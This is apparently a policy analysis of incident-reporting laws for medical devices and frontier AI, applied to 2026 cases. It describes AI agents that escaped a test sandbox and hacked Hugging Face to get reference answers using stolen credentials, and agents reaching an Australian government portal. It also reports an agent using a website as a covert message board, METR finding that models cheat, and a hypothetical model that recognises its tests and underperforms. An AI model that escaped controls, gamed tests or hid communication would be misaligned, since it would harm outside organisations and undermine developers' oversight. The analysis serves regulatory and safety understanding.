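Hospitals have a narrower duty. They must report deaths and serious injuries linked to devices, but reporting a malfunction that hurt nobody is voluntary. If the technician repairs the infusion pump's alarm without reporting the fault, the manufacturer may never hear of it and the FDA will receive no report.

### The European wording for devices

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, 2017/745, requires manufacturers to report a "serious incident", which it defines as any incident that "directly or indirectly led, might have led or might lead" to death, a serious deterioration in someone's health or a serious public health threat. Incidents include malfunctions, declines in performance and inadequate instructions.

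"Might have led" covers a near miss, such as a ventilator that stops while a nurse happens to be beside the patient. "Might lead" covers possible future harm, much as the American test does, and would include the pump alarm that failed on the bench. On its face, "might" requires less probability than "would be likely to". The FDA's "not remote" reading makes the two tests more similar, but it appears in guidance, while the European wording is in the law itself.

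Under the regulation, a manufacturer that is unsure whether an incident is reportable must still report it within the normal time limit. That limit is 15 days for most serious incidents, 10 days for a death or an unanticipated serious deterioration in health, and 2 days for a serious public health threat. The manufacturer may send an incomplete report first to meet the deadline.

Manufacturers must report a trend in less serious incidents if their frequency or severity rises by a statistically significant amount and the increase could affect the balance between the device's benefits and risks. A similar rule for the Buncefield gauge might have made its repeated sticking reportable, even if each episode alone had seemed minor.

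### Late, misfiled and unread reports

A broad duty to report medical device malfunctions even when no one was harmed can produce a very large number of reports. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers to the US Food and Drug Administration* (Everhart et al., 2025) covers 4.43 million manufacturer reports filed between September 2019 and December 2022. About 2.87 million concerned malfunctions, or roughly 860,000 a year. Malfunction reports outnumbered injury reports by nearly two to one and death reports by about 200 to one.

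The number of malfunctions was higher still, because since 2018 the FDA has allowed manufacturers to report many malfunctions of certain established devices in a single quarterly summary.

Everhart and colleagues found that manufacturers had filed 71% of all reports within 30 days of learning of the event, 4.5% between 31 and 180 days, and 9.1% after more than 180 days. The remaining reports, about 15%, had missing or invalid dates, so nobody could tell whether they were on time. A few companies accounted for more than half of the late reports, which suggests that the FDA could improve punctuality considerably by pursuing a small number of manufacturers. The figures exclude events that manufacturers never reported.

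In a 2021 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Lalani and colleagues estimated that about 23% of medical device reports in which the patient had died were filed as something other than a death, such as an injury or a malfunction. A regulator that reads the most serious categories first could overlook these deaths.

In 2009 the inspector general of the US health department found that FDA analysts did not consistently read medical device reports promptly or document their follow-up, and that the agency rarely acted when companies reported late. The annual number of reports had roughly doubled in four years, to about 150,000 in 2007, and has since grown many times over. Software can sort some of them, but a report's usefulness still depends on its description of the fault, which may be brief or incomplete.

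The FDA also kept many reports out of public view. For about two decades it let some manufacturers file periodic summaries of well-known problems instead of individual reports. Kaiser Health News revealed in 2019 that companies had reported at least 1.1 million incidents this way since 2016. For surgical staplers, which close wounds inside the body, the public database received 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions in 2016, while companies filed nearly 10,000 malfunction reports in the hidden one. A surgeon who searched the public database would have badly underestimated how often staplers failed.

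The FDA replied that summaries had let its staff review well-understood events more efficiently and focus on new dangers. That aim is reasonable when hundreds of thousands of reports arrive, but the FDA could have pursued it without withholding the totals from doctors. The agency ended the arrangement in 2019 and released the old data, covering about 5.7 million incidents. It still warns users of its public database that reports may be incomplete, inaccurate, late or unverified, and that they cannot be used alone to calculate how often a device fails.

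## State AI laws in the United States, tested on the incidents of 2026

Medical device makers must report some dangerous malfunctions before anyone is hurt. Three US states now require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, to report incidents, but mostly after a death, an injury or massive damage. California's SB 53 came first, in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share its definition of a reportable event.

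In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) concluded that OpenAI arguably had no legal duty to report the breach.

### Four kinds of critical safety incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "critical safety incident" as any of four events:

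- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results. (The weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine its output.)
- Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

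A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model that evades the control of its developer or user.

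The first three categories are harm triggers. Under SB 53, a developer that lost control of a model for a week, or had the weights of the world's most capable model stolen, would not have to report it until somebody was hurt. Only the fourth category is a no-harm trigger, and it applies only if the model deceives its developer.

None of the four covers a failed safeguard or a loss of assessment capability. If a developer found after a release that its tests for dangerous capabilities had been faulty, SB 53 would not expressly require it to tell the state. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which could include the original, mistaken test result.

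SB 53's whistleblower section defines "critical safety incident" more broadly. Under that definition, the theft of model weights counts if it causes property damage or loss, even if nobody is hurt. But the definition only helps determine which employees the law protects, not what the company has to report.

### Deadlines, recipients and penalties

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same four categories, but give developers less time to report and set larger penalties for repeat offenders.

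| | California | New York | Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reporting duty takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Ordinary time limit | 15 days from discovering the incident | 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred, or from learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it has | 72 hours from learning such facts |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority | Same | Same |
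| Recipient of ordinary reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and its attorney general |
| Content | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model | Same | Same |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records requests; anonymised yearly report to the legislature and governor from January 2027 | Same, from January 2028 | Same, from January 2029 |
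| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, had proposed California's 15-day deadline and would have required a report only once an incident had definitely occurred. Legislative leaders won the 72-hour deadline and the "reasonable belief" test in negotiations, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The test may matter more than the deadline. In California, a developer that is still investigating can argue that it has not yet discovered a critical safety incident, but in New York it will have to report once the facts make one reasonably likely.

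The duty to report incidents under the Illinois Act begins when the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, because the section on incident reports has no separate start date. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists incident reporting among the duties that begin in 2028, but the Act gives that date for the published safety framework and the annual audit.

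Every frontier developer has to report, but the penalties apply only to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A start-up that trained a frontier model and failed to report would break the law but face no fine under it. For the smallest company that could be fined, a $1 million fine is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

If a developer's model breaks into another organisation's systems, none of the three laws requires the developer to notify that organisation. Reports under these laws go to the state, though other laws may require the developer to notify the organisation.

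### Summaries of internal risk assessments

Large frontier developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, whether or not an incident has occurred. These summaries are due every three months by default. In California, a developer can choose another reasonable schedule and inform the Office of Emergency Services in writing, but in New York and Illinois the state must agree to the change.

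This duty could reveal problems with models the public has never used, which is where the Hugging Face breach began, but it covers only assessments the developer has made. Arnold and Llerena warn that such a duty can encourage companies to skip risk assessments, or do them less rigorously, unless the law sets minimum requirements. The state laws partly guard against this. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses the risk from internal use and can be fined for not following it, but the developer writes the framework itself.

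The summary also does not have to list individual events. If a developer lost the means to assess a model, it might have no assessment to summarise, in which case the state would receive nothing. A nuclear plant operator that lost its means of assessment would have to telephone the regulator.

The state laws also differ on sharing the summaries. New York's office may pass them to other government bodies. California and Illinois expressly allow officials to share incident reports, including with the federal government, but the provisions do not mention the summaries. Arnold and Llerena object to such restrictions because states often lack the resources and expertise to deal with national security threats.

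### The incidents and how they came to light

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It turned off some of the usual safeguards and ran the models in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. Agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model reached the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to get the answers to the test.

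IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* summarises Hugging Face's reconstruction, which recovered about 17,600 actions by the intruder between 9 and 13 July. The company reported that the agents accessed five customer datasets, all apparently related to cyberattack tests. It found no effect on other customers' models or data.

The table compares this breach with two later disclosures. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme.

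| Incident | Date in 2026 | When OpenAI knew | Notice to the victim or a government | Public disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breach of Hugging Face | 9–13 July | By 21 July | Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI on 21 July, with a further account on 26 August |
| Access to an Australian Medicare portal | Unclear | August | Australian government told on 10 September | By 16 November, when California's complaint cited incidents involving Australian government websites |
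| Agent in a training run reaches an outside chatbot | 20 September | Within minutes, according to California | Unclear | By 16 November, in the same complaint |

OpenAI publicly acknowledged its role in the Hugging Face breach eight days after the last recorded action. A report to California by that date would have met the state's 15-day deadline, but it was unclear whether OpenAI had to file one.

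OpenAI was slower to report the Medicare case. It told the Australian government between 10 and 40 days after learning of the access, depending on when in August it found out, so it would have missed a 72-hour deadline either way. But the American laws would not have required OpenAI to tell Australia, and would have required a report to a state only if the event fitted one of the four categories.

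The problem on 20 September was OpenAI's response. California alleges that OpenAI detected the agent's behaviour within minutes but that the training run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. OpenAI had tightened its security before the incident because of the July breach.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His complaint also cites incidents involving the code repository RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and OpenAI's own research infrastructure. It alleges that by the time of the suit, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents but had told investigators of more than 80. These incidents were not necessarily all successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations.

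OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singled out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. If he is right, a list of OpenAI's incidents covers only part of the problem.

Some of these events did harm and were more than near misses. Hugging Face had to contain and investigate an intrusion, and the intruder had access to its customers' data. Unauthorised access to a government portal also harms that government, even if the intruder changes nothing. The Hugging Face breach was a near miss only in relation to something worse, such as an attack on a hospital or a power grid. The state laws did not cover it because it did too little damage for the first three categories and the fourth requires deception.

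California's complaint describes more than 80 incidents as "loss of control", but under SB 53 a loss of control is reportable in itself only if it causes death or bodily injury.

### Did OpenAI have to report the breach?

Only California's law was in force in July. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the law's first three categories did not apply. Arnold and Llerena considered the fourth a few days after OpenAI's first statement and found it uncertain whether each part was met. What OpenAI and others have published since weakens some of those doubts.

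One of the models was unreleased, but that did not matter under SB 53. The law defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, and the reporting form must include a question about whether the incident involved internal use.

The agents clearly got around OpenAI's controls, reaching the internet even though OpenAI had intended to keep them off it. In an August post, quoted in Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), the company acknowledged that capable agents could now "work around technical controls" without proper safeguards.

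Deception is harder to establish. Arnold and Llerena suggested that the agents might have deceived OpenAI by trying to complete its test with stolen answers. But they noted that public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing, and that the agents may just have used every available means to solve the task. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute took a similar view in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. She objected to calling the models "rogue" and attributed the breach to a faulty reward for a task that OpenAI had given them.

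Hugging Face's reconstruction supports the suggestion that the agents cheated, because they appeared to look for the reference solutions instead of solving the problem. But SB 53 covers deception only if it is against the developer and aimed at subverting the developer's controls or monitoring. Stolen answers would have misled OpenAI about the agents' ability, which would count only if the test itself was a form of monitoring. The agents also used stolen credentials, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), but presenting these to Hugging Face's systems deceived Hugging Face rather than OpenAI.

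California alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of earlier escapes. This also does not settle whether there was deception. Staff may have missed signs that an agent hid, or nobody may have been looking.

The exemption for evaluations probably did not apply. It covers a test designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception that subverts the developer's controls. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking ability inside a closed environment. Arnold and Llerena knew of nothing to suggest that an attack on a real company was anticipated, and the later accounts are consistent with that. The exemption is even less likely to cover the episode of 20 September, because it took place during training.

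Arnold and Llerena thought the last element, demonstrating materially increased catastrophic risk, would be the hardest to satisfy. Most improvements in a model's abilities increase what it could do in a disaster, and a breach with limited costs and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties.

The case for this element is now stronger. The breach involved a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control, which are two of the three kinds of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk. On 26 August OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot". If California's figures are right, such losses of control were not isolated. In September the legislators who wrote the three laws said that much of the country's digital infrastructure would be at risk if researchers could not reliably prevent such behaviour. But a view they gave after the event is weak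 evidence of what the laws mean, and they did not claim that OpenAI had broken any of them.

The word "increased" is also a problem because the law does not specify a baseline. An incident may reveal a risk that already existed, and a company that has since improved its security can argue that the risk has fallen.

Based on the published facts, deception is now the weakest part of the case for mandatory reporting. OpenAI could reasonably have concluded that the breach did not qualify, and a regulator could reasonably have disagreed. That ambiguity is a poor result for a breach that OpenAI called "unprecedented".

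The timing makes the test harder to apply. OpenAI knew of the breach by 21 July, so any report to California would have been due by 5 August, three weeks before the company published its further account. New York's "reasonable belief" test would help a company that is unsure of the facts, but not one that knows the facts and doubts whether they amount to "deception". Arnold and Llerena call this a chicken-and-egg problem, because a report is meant to produce the information the company needs to decide whether to file one.

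A report might not have revealed much anyway, because SB 53 requires only the date, a reason, a short description and a statement about internal use, and OpenAI's public posts already contained more than that. Arnold and Llerena wanted to know how difficult the escape had been, how quickly OpenAI had detected it, how the models differed from the public versions and when testing would restart. They also asked whether similar incidents had happened before, a question that California's investigation later made more pressing.

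### Whether any developer filed a report

Outsiders cannot reliably find out whether OpenAI or any other developer has reported an incident under SB 53. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and the Office of Emergency Services' first yearly report, due from 1 January 2027, will combine the incidents without naming companies. If it shows that the office reviewed no incidents, OpenAI probably did not file a report about Hugging Face, but if it shows one or two, readers may still not know who reported them.

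California's lawsuit leaves the question open, because the grounds CBS News lists are public nuisance and violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law, not failure to report under SB 53. OpenAI may have filed a report, or Bonta may have decided that the fourth category was too hard to prove. OpenAI disputed an earlier accusation under SB 53, which concerned the release of a model (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

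The state is seeking $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation it proves. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be $400,000, less than the maximum penalty under SB 53 for a single unreported incident. The state also wants an injunction that would force OpenAI to change how it tests its models, and this could matter much more than the penalties.

A coalition of state attorneys general demanded information from OpenAI in August, and Bonta's office announced an investigation in September. OpenAI then told the state about more than 80 incidents, but *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports Bonta's complaint that the company gave too little detail on dozens of them. An investigation can obtain such information without a reporting duty, but in this case it began only after a public breach.

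### The case for a wider trigger

Arnold and Llerena would require reports of the most serious events, such as model theft or loss of control, even if they cause no harm. Deception would remain a sufficient reason to report but not a necessary one. More broadly, they want the duty to report to depend on what would most change how governments and the public understand risk, which could include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or cyberattack, and failures of safety or security. The present narrow categories could then trigger more demanding disclosures.

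The Hugging Face breach would be reportable on any of those grounds. As a legal threshold, though, "unexpected" is no easier to apply than "deceptive", because a developer that expects its models to misbehave could say that nothing surprised it. Arnold and Llerena address this by giving an agency limited power to refine the triggers as experience accumulates, and that power is essential to their proposal. The NRC left "major" undefined for 30 years and received many unnecessary reports until it endorsed a list of specific thresholds.

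They also want agencies to be able to demand more detail and investigate, and to share what they learn with legislators, federal officials, allied governments and companies exposed to the same weakness. This responds to the failure at Reagan airport, where the FAA had thousands of records of close encounters but did not act on them.

To limit the burden, they propose that companies report many incidents periodically instead of urgently. When an incident needs a quick response, a company could send a simple notice first and a full account after dealing with the problem. They would also let companies anonymise and combine reports. That would protect companies that look hard for problems, but a regulator that could not tell which developer had lost control of its models would not know where to send an inspector.

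### The case for narrow triggers

Some in the AI industry opposed even the present duties. OpenAI warned lawmakers that SB 53 could become the "CEQA of AI innovation" (Albergotti, 2025, *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks*). CEQA is a 1970 California environmental law that critics blame for decades of lawsuits over new housing. An analyst writing for Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, objected that the bill lacked clear standards and would punish missing paperwork instead of tangible harm. Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, supported the bill because it thought the requirements would formalise what leading companies already did.

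Writing a report takes little work when it consists of a date and a few paragraphs. Deciding which events to report takes more, as nuclear operators pointed out in 2000 when they faced the prospect of screening every component failure. Smaller companies may find this harder. AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* argues that large developers can absorb the cost of new safety rules more easily than their competitors. But it is more about audits and broader legal duties than incident reports, and the state laws already exclude models trained with less than 10²⁶ operations.

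Too many reports could also bury the important ones. Eighty incidents at one company would not, given that the FDA receives hundreds of thousands of reports of device malfunctions a year. But the number of reports depends heavily on what counts as an incident. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, found that the models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If every attempt were reportable, a regulator would receive many reports of behaviour it already knew about. This is a good reason to exclude cheating that stays within the test, but not cases where a model reaches another organisation's computers.

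The demand for clear standards is reasonable, but it is not an argument for the present law. The fourth category is vague, so companies have to work out what it means, and it is also narrow, so regulators hear about few events.

Trade secrets are a weaker objection because all three laws exempt reports from public records requests. Depending on the state, officials either must or may consider trade secrets before sharing a report. Some confidentiality is also justified because a detailed account of how a model escaped could help someone repeat the escape.

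Companies have a better reason to fear lawsuits, because none of the three laws bars the attorney general from using an incident report against the developer that filed it. In Illinois the reports will go directly to the attorney general, the only official who can sue for penalties under the Act. OpenAI told California's investigators about more than 80 incidents, and Bonta used the total to argue that the Hugging Face incident was part of a pattern. Companies now have one more reason to decide that a doubtful event does not count as deception. NASA's aviation scheme reduces this problem by keeping the reports away from the regulator. A state that wants to use reports to punish developers will have to define the reporting trigger clearly enough that they cannot easily find reasons not to report.

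### Changes since the breach

New York and Illinois could not have taken the Hugging Face breach into account when they wrote their laws. New York settled its final text in March 2026, and Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July, three days before the first recorded action in the breach.

In September the legislators behind the three laws called on AI companies to negotiate a pact on the pace of development, with independent verification, which they described as an addition to government action. In the same month OpenAI dropped its opposition to four California bills, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed two of them. AI Central describes the result as a state framework for independent AI audits. Audits may reveal incidents that a developer failed to report, but they do not change which incidents must be reported.

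Federal policy was less settled. According to Government Technology, the president issued an executive order in late 2025 intended to limit state regulation of AI, and states that did not comply risked losing federal broadband funding. An executive order does not by itself repeal a state law, and Illinois passed its Act anyway. WTTW's *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker, when he signed it, complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation. After the breach, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules, including incident reporting. In September, Senate negotiators were still drafting a bill that would require developers to design their products to minimise catastrophic risks.

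Under the state laws, a state can let developers comply with a future federal reporting rule instead of its own if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent. New York would still require copies of the reports, and Illinois would accept only a federal regime that also includes independent audits. SB 53 also does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

Unless legislators intervene, the New York and Illinois duties will begin on 1 January 2027 with the same four incident categories that left it unclear whether the Hugging Face breach was reportable. California's law requires a yearly review of several definitions, including "frontier model", but not of "critical safety incident". New York has more room to change its requirements without a new statute, because the state's office may write rules to implement the law and consider additional reporting requirements that would "facilitate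 safety and transparency". The office could try to use that power to require reports of serious loss-of-control events that involve no deception or injury, although a developer might challenge such a rule as going beyond the law's definition.

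## The EU AI Act and its code of practice

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the European Union, though it may not have had to report it to California. Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required such reports from providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the companies that offer the most advanced models in the EU. The Act presumes that a model falls into this category if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, one-tenth of California's threshold.

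Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to track, document and report "without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models, and where appropriate to national authorities. Article 55 also requires providers to evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks and protect the models from cyberattack.

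### How far the definition depends on harm

"Serious incident" has a different meaning here from the one in aviation law. Article 3(49), which the European Commission (2025) quotes in draft guidance, defines it as an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four outcomes:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
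- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The AI Act requires a provider to report an incident only after harm has happened. The EU's rules for medical devices also cover an incident that "might have led or might lead" to harm, but lawmakers did not use that wider wording in the AI Act. The Act does require providers to assess harm that could happen, because it defines systemic risk to include "reasonably foreseeable" negative effects.

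The outcome on fundamental rights comes closest to covering events without an obvious victim. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so an agent that opened a database of customers' personal details might cause a serious incident even if nobody lost money. The outcome on infrastructure is much narrower. If an agent cut off a town's electricity for two hours and engineers fully restored it, the provider could argue that the disruption was not irreversible.

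### The code's deadlines

Article 55 sets no deadline in days. The code of practice does, for providers that choose to follow it. Independent experts drafted the code as a voluntary way to comply with the Act, and the Commission published it in July 2025. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets these limits for an initial report, counted from when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved:

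| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
| --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the exfiltration of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

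The deadlines apply even if a provider only suspects "with reasonable likelihood" a causal link between its model and the harm, a test much like New York's. The initial report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the response, and the provider can note what it does not yet know. The provider must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. A final report, including a root cause analysis, is due within 60 days of resolution.

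The code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. It also requires providers to have ways of recording, in advance, the information needed to explain an incident, because that information may be scattered, lost or overwritten by the time they learn of the incident.

The four outcomes in Article 3(49) do not include cybersecurity breaches. Under the code, exfiltration occurs if an unauthorised person, or the model itself, gains access to the weights in secure storage or transfers them out. On a natural reading, a provider must report stolen weights within five days even if nobody has misused them. The three US state laws would not require a report of the theft until somebody was hurt.

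The code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority, so a provider could dispute this reading and argue that a theft counts only if it also causes one of the four outcomes, such as serious harm to property. But harm to property already has a 15-day limit, so that interpretation would leave the five-day category with little purpose. The AI Office has the better argument about what the code means, though a voluntary code cannot widen the legal definition.

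### Near misses in the code

The code defines a near miss as "a situation in which a serious incident could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". It mentions near misses in four other places.

| Provision | What the provider does with a near miss | Reported or only tracked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measure 1.3 | Reviews its safety framework, the document describing how it manages risk, if the near miss suggests that a model's risks are unacceptable | Tracked. If the review changes the framework, the AI Office receives the new version and the reasons for the changes |
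| Measure 2.1 | Considers it when listing the risks a model could pose | Tracked |
| Measure 7.6 | Updates its report on the model if the near miss materially undermines the case for accepting the risks | Reported indirectly, through the update |
| Measure 9.2 | Includes data on near misses that form part of a pattern connected with a serious incident | Reported, but only once a serious incident has occurred, and not necessarily in the initial report |

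Providers do not have to report a near miss promptly by itself. Suppose an AI agent tries to break into a hospital's network and the firewall stops it. The provider must consider the attempt in its own risk assessment, but need not notify anyone within a fixed time. If another agent got through a month later, the earlier attempt would belong in one of the follow-up reports on that break-in.

### When the case for accepting a risk fails

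A signatory must write a Model Report for the AI Office before it puts a model on the market. Measure 7.2 requires the report to justify in detail why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, and to list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

Measure 7.6 requires an update if the provider has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the justification "has been materially undermined". The code gives five examples of such grounds:

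- one of the conditions that the provider listed in advance has come about
- the model's abilities or tendencies have changed materially, or will do so, for example through further training or new tools
- people are using the model, or building it into other systems, in a materially different way
- a serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one
- developments have materially undermined the "external validity" of the tests, have materially improved testing methods, or otherwise suggest that the risk assessment is materially inaccurate

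A test result has external validity if it is a good guide to how the model behaves outside the test. The last example therefore covers a safety assessment that turns out to be wrong, even if the model has harmed nobody. None of the US state laws has an equivalent.

"Reasonable grounds" is an objective test, so a provider cannot escape the duty by sincerely believing that its assessment is still sound. The AI Office could challenge that opinion, whereas Boeing could rely on its own opinion that the missing cockpit alert did not matter. The conditions listed in advance could also work as reportable action levels if the provider made them specific enough to observe. But the provider writes them, so it could weaken the duty by keeping them vague.

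The weakness is that the only deadline expressed in days starts when the provider approves an update, rather than when it discovers the problem. The provider "should" complete the update "within a reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of the grounds for it. It must then give the AI Office access within five business days of the update being "confirmed", meaning approved under the provider's own governance procedures.

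The update must also include the results of a full new risk assessment, and the code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. The provider may have repaired its assessment by the time the AI Office receives the update, and the Office will have had no warning that the provider lacked a valid one for several weeks. A US nuclear operator that discovers a serious unanalysed condition must telephone the regulator within eight hours and can complete its analysis later.

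The code's regular reporting would not necessarily fill the gap. Providers must normally send a new Model Report for their most capable models every six months, but not for a model whose capabilities, propensities and affordances (roughly, what it can do, what it tends to do, and what tools and access it has) are unchanged. A provider that discovers a test was invalid might therefore not have to send a new report, because the discovery does not change the model.

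Measure 7.6 therefore imposes a real duty to redo a failed safety assessment and report the result, but this is a poor substitute for a duty to notify the regulator that the assessment has failed.

### A model that recognised its tests

Suppose a provider tests whether its model can help someone make a biological weapon. The model succeeds in 13% of runs, and the provider releases it because the provider's limit is 20%. A month later, a researcher reads the model's reasoning from the tests and finds that in 90% of the runs it included a statement that the model was probably being tested. The model succeeded in 10% of those runs and in 40% of the others.

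If the model behaves in ordinary use as it did on the tasks it did not recognise as tests, its true success rate is twice the limit. The comparison does not prove this, because those tasks may also have been easier. But the comparison gives the provider reason to doubt the result it relied on for the release.

The incident deadlines do not apply, because the discovery has not led to any of the listed harms. The discovery is probably not a near miss either, because there was no particular occasion when a serious incident almost happened. If the model deliberately underperformed, its behaviour would count as deception under the code, but deception alone does not start a reporting deadline.

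Measure 7.6 does apply, because the provider has reasonable grounds to think that its justification has been materially undermined. The tests' external validity is in doubt, since they may no longer show how the model behaves in use. The provider has to design tests that the model is less likely to recognise, carry out a full assessment and update its Model Report.

A provider might spend 10 business days checking the old runs, 20 on new tests and 10 on analysis and approval, none of which has a fixed limit. If it then takes the full five days allowed for sending the update, the AI Office would learn of the problem after nine weeks.

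Meanwhile, the code does not clearly require the provider to withdraw the model. Measure 4.2 requires restrictions or other measures if the provider has not determined the risks to be acceptable, or can foresee that they will soon be unacceptable. A cautious provider would conclude that its earlier determination no longer had a basis, but another might treat it as valid until the new tests contradicted it. An early notice would let the AI Office take part in that decision while the model was still in use.

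The provider might also conclude from the old runs that the recognition made no material difference, in which case it would send no update. The AI Office could disagree only after finding out about the discovery.

### Who has to follow the code

The Commission's list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Until the EU publishes a harmonised technical standard, Article 55 lets signatories rely on the code to show that they comply with the Act.

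A provider that has not signed the code is still bound by Article 55 and can show compliance by other appropriate means, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. It must report serious incidents "without undue delay", but the code's deadlines of two to 15 days and its duty to update a Model Report do not apply. If the provider's tests became invalid, it would still be legally required to evaluate the model and assess its risks, but Article 55 does not expressly require it to tell the AI Office that the tests were no longer valid.

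### What the Commission has enforced

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. It can demand documents and conduct its own evaluation of a model. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), it can also require measures to reduce risk and, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall a model. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* puts the maximum fine for failures such as inadequate safeguards at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Models on the market before August 2025 have a transitional period.

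Mätzler dates the AI Office's first formal requests for information to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, had confirmed the requests by the 26th. Mondaq describes one set of requests about security, independent testing and the monitoring of models after release, and another sent to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data. The number of requests is therefore a poor measure of how closely the Commission is examining safety.

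OpenAI and Anthropic both received requests about their incidents. The Commission had found the information they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report that Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* summarised in October. At that point the Commission had not established a breach of the Act or imposed a penalty.

### Which incidents OpenAI reported

Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told the Commission about their incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Anthropic's models had gained access to the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests.

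OpenAI did not report every incident. Its agents targeted the software registry RubyGems in May, and independent security researchers made this public in September. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed OpenAI had filed no formal report. The company also had not reported an incident in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised message board. Euractiv inferred that OpenAI might be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly.

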